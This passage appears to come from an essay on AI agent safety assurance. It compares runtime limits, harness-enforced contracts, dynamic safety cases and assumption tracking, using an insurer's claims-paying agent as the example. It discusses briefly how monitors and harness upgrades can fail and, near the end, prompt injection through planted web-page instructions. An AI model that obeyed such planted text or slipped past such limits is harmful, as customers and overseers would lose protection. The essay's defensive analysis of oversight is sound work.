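Ng, Han and colleagues (2026) argue in *Agent Safety Should Be a Runtime Contract* that safety should come from the harness, not from training. The preventive part of their contract blocks dangerous actions, for example with restricted permissions, isolated networks and requests for human approval. The evidential part requires that, before a task counts as finished, the log contain proof that a program can check without relying on what the model wrote, such as a rerun of the tests or a lookup in an outside record.

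The log has to be hard to falsify. Each entry $e_i$ therefore gets a hash that also depends on the hash of the entry before it:

$$h_i = H(e_i, h_{i-1})$$

Altering one entry invalidates all later hashes. For the insurer, the required proof might be an entry showing the customer's policy record, an entry showing the estimate, and the result of a separate program that compares both with the payment.

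Ng and colleagues argue against relying on training. They don't write specifically about external changes, but their reasoning applies there too. A $2,000 cap works the same way after a new document, a new harness or a rewritten page, so the operator doesn't need to know that anything has changed. *Proof-Carrying Agent Actions* (2026) notes that the software that runs agents changes constantly and argues that "Governance cannot restart every time the runtime changes", so it proposes one neutral description that fits many such systems.

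As evidence, Ng and colleagues surveyed 52 reported incidents between 2016 and January 2026. They judged that a layered harness could have fully prevented 40 of them and reduced the harm in 11. They attributed only one, involving Meta's game-playing system CICERO, mainly to the system's own goals. This evidence is weaker than it looks because they decided in hindsight what a limit could have stopped, and it is much easier to write a rule for an accident that has already happened. They present the survey as a sign of a recurring pattern, not as proof about each case. They also found that only 2 of 12 public agent systems and harnesses document a check of evidence before the agent submits its work, so there is little practical experience with that part of the contract.

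Limits depend on surroundings too. The tool in the earlier example has switched to square meters, each of which is about 10.8 square feet. Suppose repairs cost $8 per square foot.

| Damaged area the agent sends | Correct estimate | Estimate after the switch | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 (square feet) | $120 | $1,292 | The agent overpays by $1,172 |
| 100 (square feet) | $800 | $8,611 | The payment system refuses, and staff look at the claim |

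The cap catches the larger claims but not the smaller ones. A sudden rise in refused payments would probably lead staff to the cause within a day or two. A second limit of $20 per square foot would stop the $1,292 payment, which works out at $86 per square foot, provided it takes the area from the customer's claim and the price from somewhere other than the tool. Somebody would have to raise that limit as building costs rose.

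Research on such systems acknowledges this dependence. *ADF-EA* (2026), which checks the actions of agents that control devices such as heating, assumes that its contracts are correct. *Bounded Loops* (2026) notes that programmers write such checks by hand, so the monitor "becomes an object that needs measuring". It adds that a monitor checks only the current run. The insurer therefore learns that today's payments stayed within the cap, but not whether next month's will.

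Adding more limits makes them harder to reason about. Ng and colleagues show that monitors can be combined with little extra work if each watches different kinds of event. When monitors watch the same events, as the cap and the price check both watch payments, the work of verifying the combination can grow exponentially, though Ng and colleagues expect it to stay manageable for small monitors.

Still, a runtime limit can be enforced by a short program that compares two numbers, which is far easier to assure than a language model in every possible context. Runtime limits therefore narrow the question of which changes count to which changes could affect the limits.

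### Dynamic safety cases

Limits stop individual actions, but they don't show whether the overall argument for the agent's safety is still sound. To address this, Denney, Pai and Habli (2015), in *Dynamic Safety Cases for Through-Life Safety Assurance*, proposed tying the argument to the running system. Gallina and colleagues describe the aim as re-evaluating at run time the assumptions that engineers made during design. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* recently raised the same concern about AI developers, criticizing them for writing safety cases mainly to justify a release, when safety engineers keep them up to date from the first design until they retire the system.

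Denney, Menzies and Pai (2023), in *Dynamic Assurance Cases*, a presentation from NASA's Ames Research Center, show how the updating could work for an aircraft that steers itself along a taxiway with a camera and a neural network. As with the indicators for driverless cars, each measurement, such as how often the aircraft strays too far from the center line, belongs to a claim in the safety case. If the safety case assumes *m* unwanted events in *N* missions, the assumed rate is *p* = *m*/*N*, and engineers should expect about

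$$t = k \cdot p$$

events in the next *k* missions. If they see no more than that, the argument stands. If they see a larger number *x*, the rate becomes

$$p' = \frac{m + x}{N + k}$$

They then recalculate the overall risk. If it has risen but is still below the target, they improve the weak safeguard or accept the risk. If it exceeds the target, they stop operating the system.

The insurer could apply this to wrong payments. It assumed a rate of 5 in 1,000, so it should expect 10 in the next 2,000 claims. Suppose staff audit all 2,000 and find 22. The combined rate is then 27 in 3,000, or 0.9%, which is still below the 1% limit.

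But this calculation mixes claims from before and after whatever changed. The rate in the latest 2,000 claims alone is 1.1%, which is above the limit. Even with live measurements, the insurer has to decide whether the first 1,000 claims are still evidence about the current agent, which is the question the every-change rule was meant to answer.

One way to reduce the problem is to give recent bad results more weight. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (Herd and Heinemann, 2026) measures performance over a moving window. Confidence in a claim rises while there are no violations and falls promptly when one occurs. Herd and Heinemann chose quick reaction over exact statistical updating. They demonstrated the method only in simulation, on software that detects traffic cones for a driver-assistance system.

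Practical applications of dynamic safety cases are scarce, according to *Towards Dynamic Safety Cases for Cobots*, which concerns robots that work alongside people. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) expects operators of the largest AI systems to have trouble processing large amounts of live evidence because they would lack common standards and tools.

Measurements also help only if somebody acts on them. Leveson (2015), in *A Systems Approach to Risk Management Through Leading Safety Indicators*, describes the Union Carbide plant at Bhopal in India, which released a toxic gas in 1984 in one of the worst industrial accidents in history. An audit two years earlier had listed faulty safety devices and dangerous practices, but the company didn't make sure that anyone corrected them. When managers turned off the refrigeration for the gas, most likely to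 save money, the plant also raised the threshold of its high-temperature alarm, which could then no longer give an early warning. An insurer that raised its limit from 1% to 2% because the agent kept exceeding it would be making the same kind of adjustment.

### A changed system or a failed assumption

Many safety engineers would object to calling the rewritten plumbing page a change to the agent. The insurer assumed that the page described the signs of a slow leak. The rewritten page no longer does, so the assumption is now false, but the system has not changed. A presentation published by the Flight Safety Foundation (2018) traces accidents in general to assumptions that were wrong from the start or became wrong over time.

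Kelly and McDermid give an example from British trains. A buzzer sounds in the cab when a train passes a signal at danger, and the safety case assumes that the driver will react. If the buzzer sounds too often, drivers may learn to cancel it without thinking, and then the safety case no longer holds, even though nobody has modified the train.

Kelly and McDermid's procedure is the same whether or not an external change counts as a change to the system. If it doesn't, the engineer puts the cross on an assumption instead of a piece of equipment, but still follows the lines to the claims that relied on it and repairs them. An operator that keeps a proper safety case therefore has to reassess the agent either way.

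The label does matter for timing and remedy. The insurer can review its harness upgrade beforehand and reverse it if the agent gets worse. It can't review the association's rewrite in advance or undo it, so it needs a way to notice the rewrite and a fallback, such as the previous night's copy of the page. The label also matters under the EU's definition of substantial modification, which leaves open-world changes to monitoring and correction. That seems reasonable for a plumbing page, but less so if the change affects customers as much as a modification that would require a new conformity assessment.

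It also depends heavily on writing assumptions down. Kelly and McDermid found that engineers often left them implicit, and an unrecorded assumption can fail without anyone noticing. Recent proposals for AI therefore concentrate on recording assumptions. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) would list, with every safety claim, the assumptions under which the claim's evidence remains valid. *Accountable partial understanding* (2026) would also track events that invalidate the argument, because traditional cases assume that the product is fairly stable and that people control the pace of change.

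Denney and colleagues' 2023 presentation describes a stricter tradition, in which an argument that has to be updated after the system enters service was never valid. By that standard, hardly any argument about an agent that reads the web could be valid. The insurer might still meet the standard by claiming less. For example, "The agent judges leaks correctly as long as the page lists the signs of a slow leak" remains true after the page is rewritten, but it no longer helps the insurer.

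### The six events under each rule

The table applies the four rules to the insurer, using the envelope described above. The last two rows give each rule's main weakness and cost.

| | Model-only | Every change | Envelope | Runtime limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optional tool field | No action | Review and a short test | Inside, so no action | No action, and the cap still applies |
| Silent switch of units | No action | Review, once somebody notices | Outside, once somebody notices | Cap stops large errors, and small ones get through |
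| 200 policy documents | No action | Review and tests on claims | Inside, so no action | No action unless a payment breaks a limit |
| Rewritten web page | No action | Review, once somebody notices | Not covered, since the envelope doesn't mention the page's content | No action unless a payment breaks a limit |
| Harness upgrade | No action | Review and broad tests | Depends on whether the release is minor | Limits hold if they run outside the harness |
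| Internet access | No action | Review and broad tests | Outside, so new evidence first | A network block prevents it until the manager removes the block |
| Misses | Every harm that comes from the surroundings | Changes that nobody notices | Harm inside the envelope | Harm within the limits, and faulty limits |
| Costs | Little for the operator, until something goes wrong | Constant reviews, many of harmless changes | Broad testing before launch | Building and checking the limits, and staff time for blocked actions |

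The rules differ most clearly on the silent switch of units. The every-change rule and the envelope rule both classify it correctly, but only once somebody notices it. Runtime limits take effect on the first large claim, even if nobody knows the cause.

With the 200 documents, by contrast, no limit stops a wrong payment for a slow leak, because each one is an ordinary sum, below the cap and at a normal price per square foot. The envelope allows the documents, so only a test after the change, or a later audit of claims, would show that the agent has started to pay for slow leaks. The audit may be slow to show it. If the rate of wrong payments doubled from 0.5% to 1%, the insurer would make about 20 wrong payments in 2,000 claims instead of 10, and staff who audited one claim in ten would expect to find two instead of one.

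In Ng and colleagues' proposal, the harness enforces the contract. This is a weakness when the harness is upgraded, because the new release could alter the enforcement. The insurer avoids this because its payment system enforces the cap, but a price check inside the harness would need testing after each upgrade. The manager who switches on internet access also removes a protection, because the network block is one of the limits. The cap on payments would not stop the agent from typing a customer's details into a form on a website.

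These results favor a combination, which need not be expensive. The insurer can record every change it makes or learns of, which takes little work, and use the envelope to decide which changes need tests beforehand. Limits and audits then cover the changes it hasn't noticed. The envelope for the documents should be narrower than the one above. A condition such as "the agent still finds the exclusion for slow leaks when a test question calls for it" would have caught the problem, and the insurer could check it automatically after each batch. The combination relies on wrong payments being small and recoverable, so it doesn't suit every agent. An agent whose first mistake could injure somebody would need more evidence before each change.

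The optional field is the hardest case to settle in principle. It is probably harmless, and an insurer that tested every such addition would waste most of its effort, but ignoring them all would eventually mean missing one that mattered.

### Who should act when the change is a supplier's or nobody's

Kelly and McDermid assign the upkeep of a safety case to the company that owns the case and operates the system. This fits the insurer well, because only the insurer knows the whole arrangement. The estimating company doesn't know that customers' agents pay claims based on its numbers, and the model's developer doesn't know that the estimating tool exists.

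But making the operator responsible for everything would be wasteful. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest the least cost avoider principle, which assigns the duty to whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply. The estimating company could warn all its customers about square meters with one message. Without it, every customer has to run its own checks, and some won't. So the supplier should give notice, and the insurer should work out what the change means for claims. If the supplier gives notice and the insurer ignores it, the insurer should bear the resulting loss.

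Suppliers have an incentive to avoid even this much, and the law doesn't always prevent it. Under the EU AI Act, the original provider of a system must normally give information and technical help to a company that turns it into a high-risk one. According to CERRE, this duty doesn't apply if the provider has clearly stated that nobody may change its system in that way. A provider can therefore avoid the duty with one sentence in its terms, although CERRE finds it unclear whether the separate duties of component suppliers would still apply. But volunteers who maintain a free tool might stop publishing it if they had to notify unknown users, so the operator that chooses such a tool should bear the risk.

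CERRE leaves open how to divide responsibility when several suppliers' systems feed into one another, as in its hospital example. Under the least-cost principle, the company that connects the systems should test the combination, and the suppliers should tell it what has changed. But a hospital or small insurer that connects systems may lack the staff to act on that information.

The plumbing association has no obligation to the insurer. It didn't ask to be part of a claims process, and it would be unreasonable to hold website owners responsible for every agent that reads their pages. The insurer chose to rely on the page and can stop at any time. It can also control when changes reach the agent by having the agent read a saved copy, which staff replace only after comparing it with the new version. Updating the copy is then the insurer's own decision, which it can review like any other.

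That option disappears once the agent can open any page on the web. If a model follows instructions planted in a web page, every customer has the same problem. The model's developer, unlike any operator, can train the model to resist those instructions, which helps all customers at once. This is where Cullen's case for safety measures in the model is strongest. The insurer would still have to decide whether an agent that pays claims needs access to the whole web to look up the price of floorboards.
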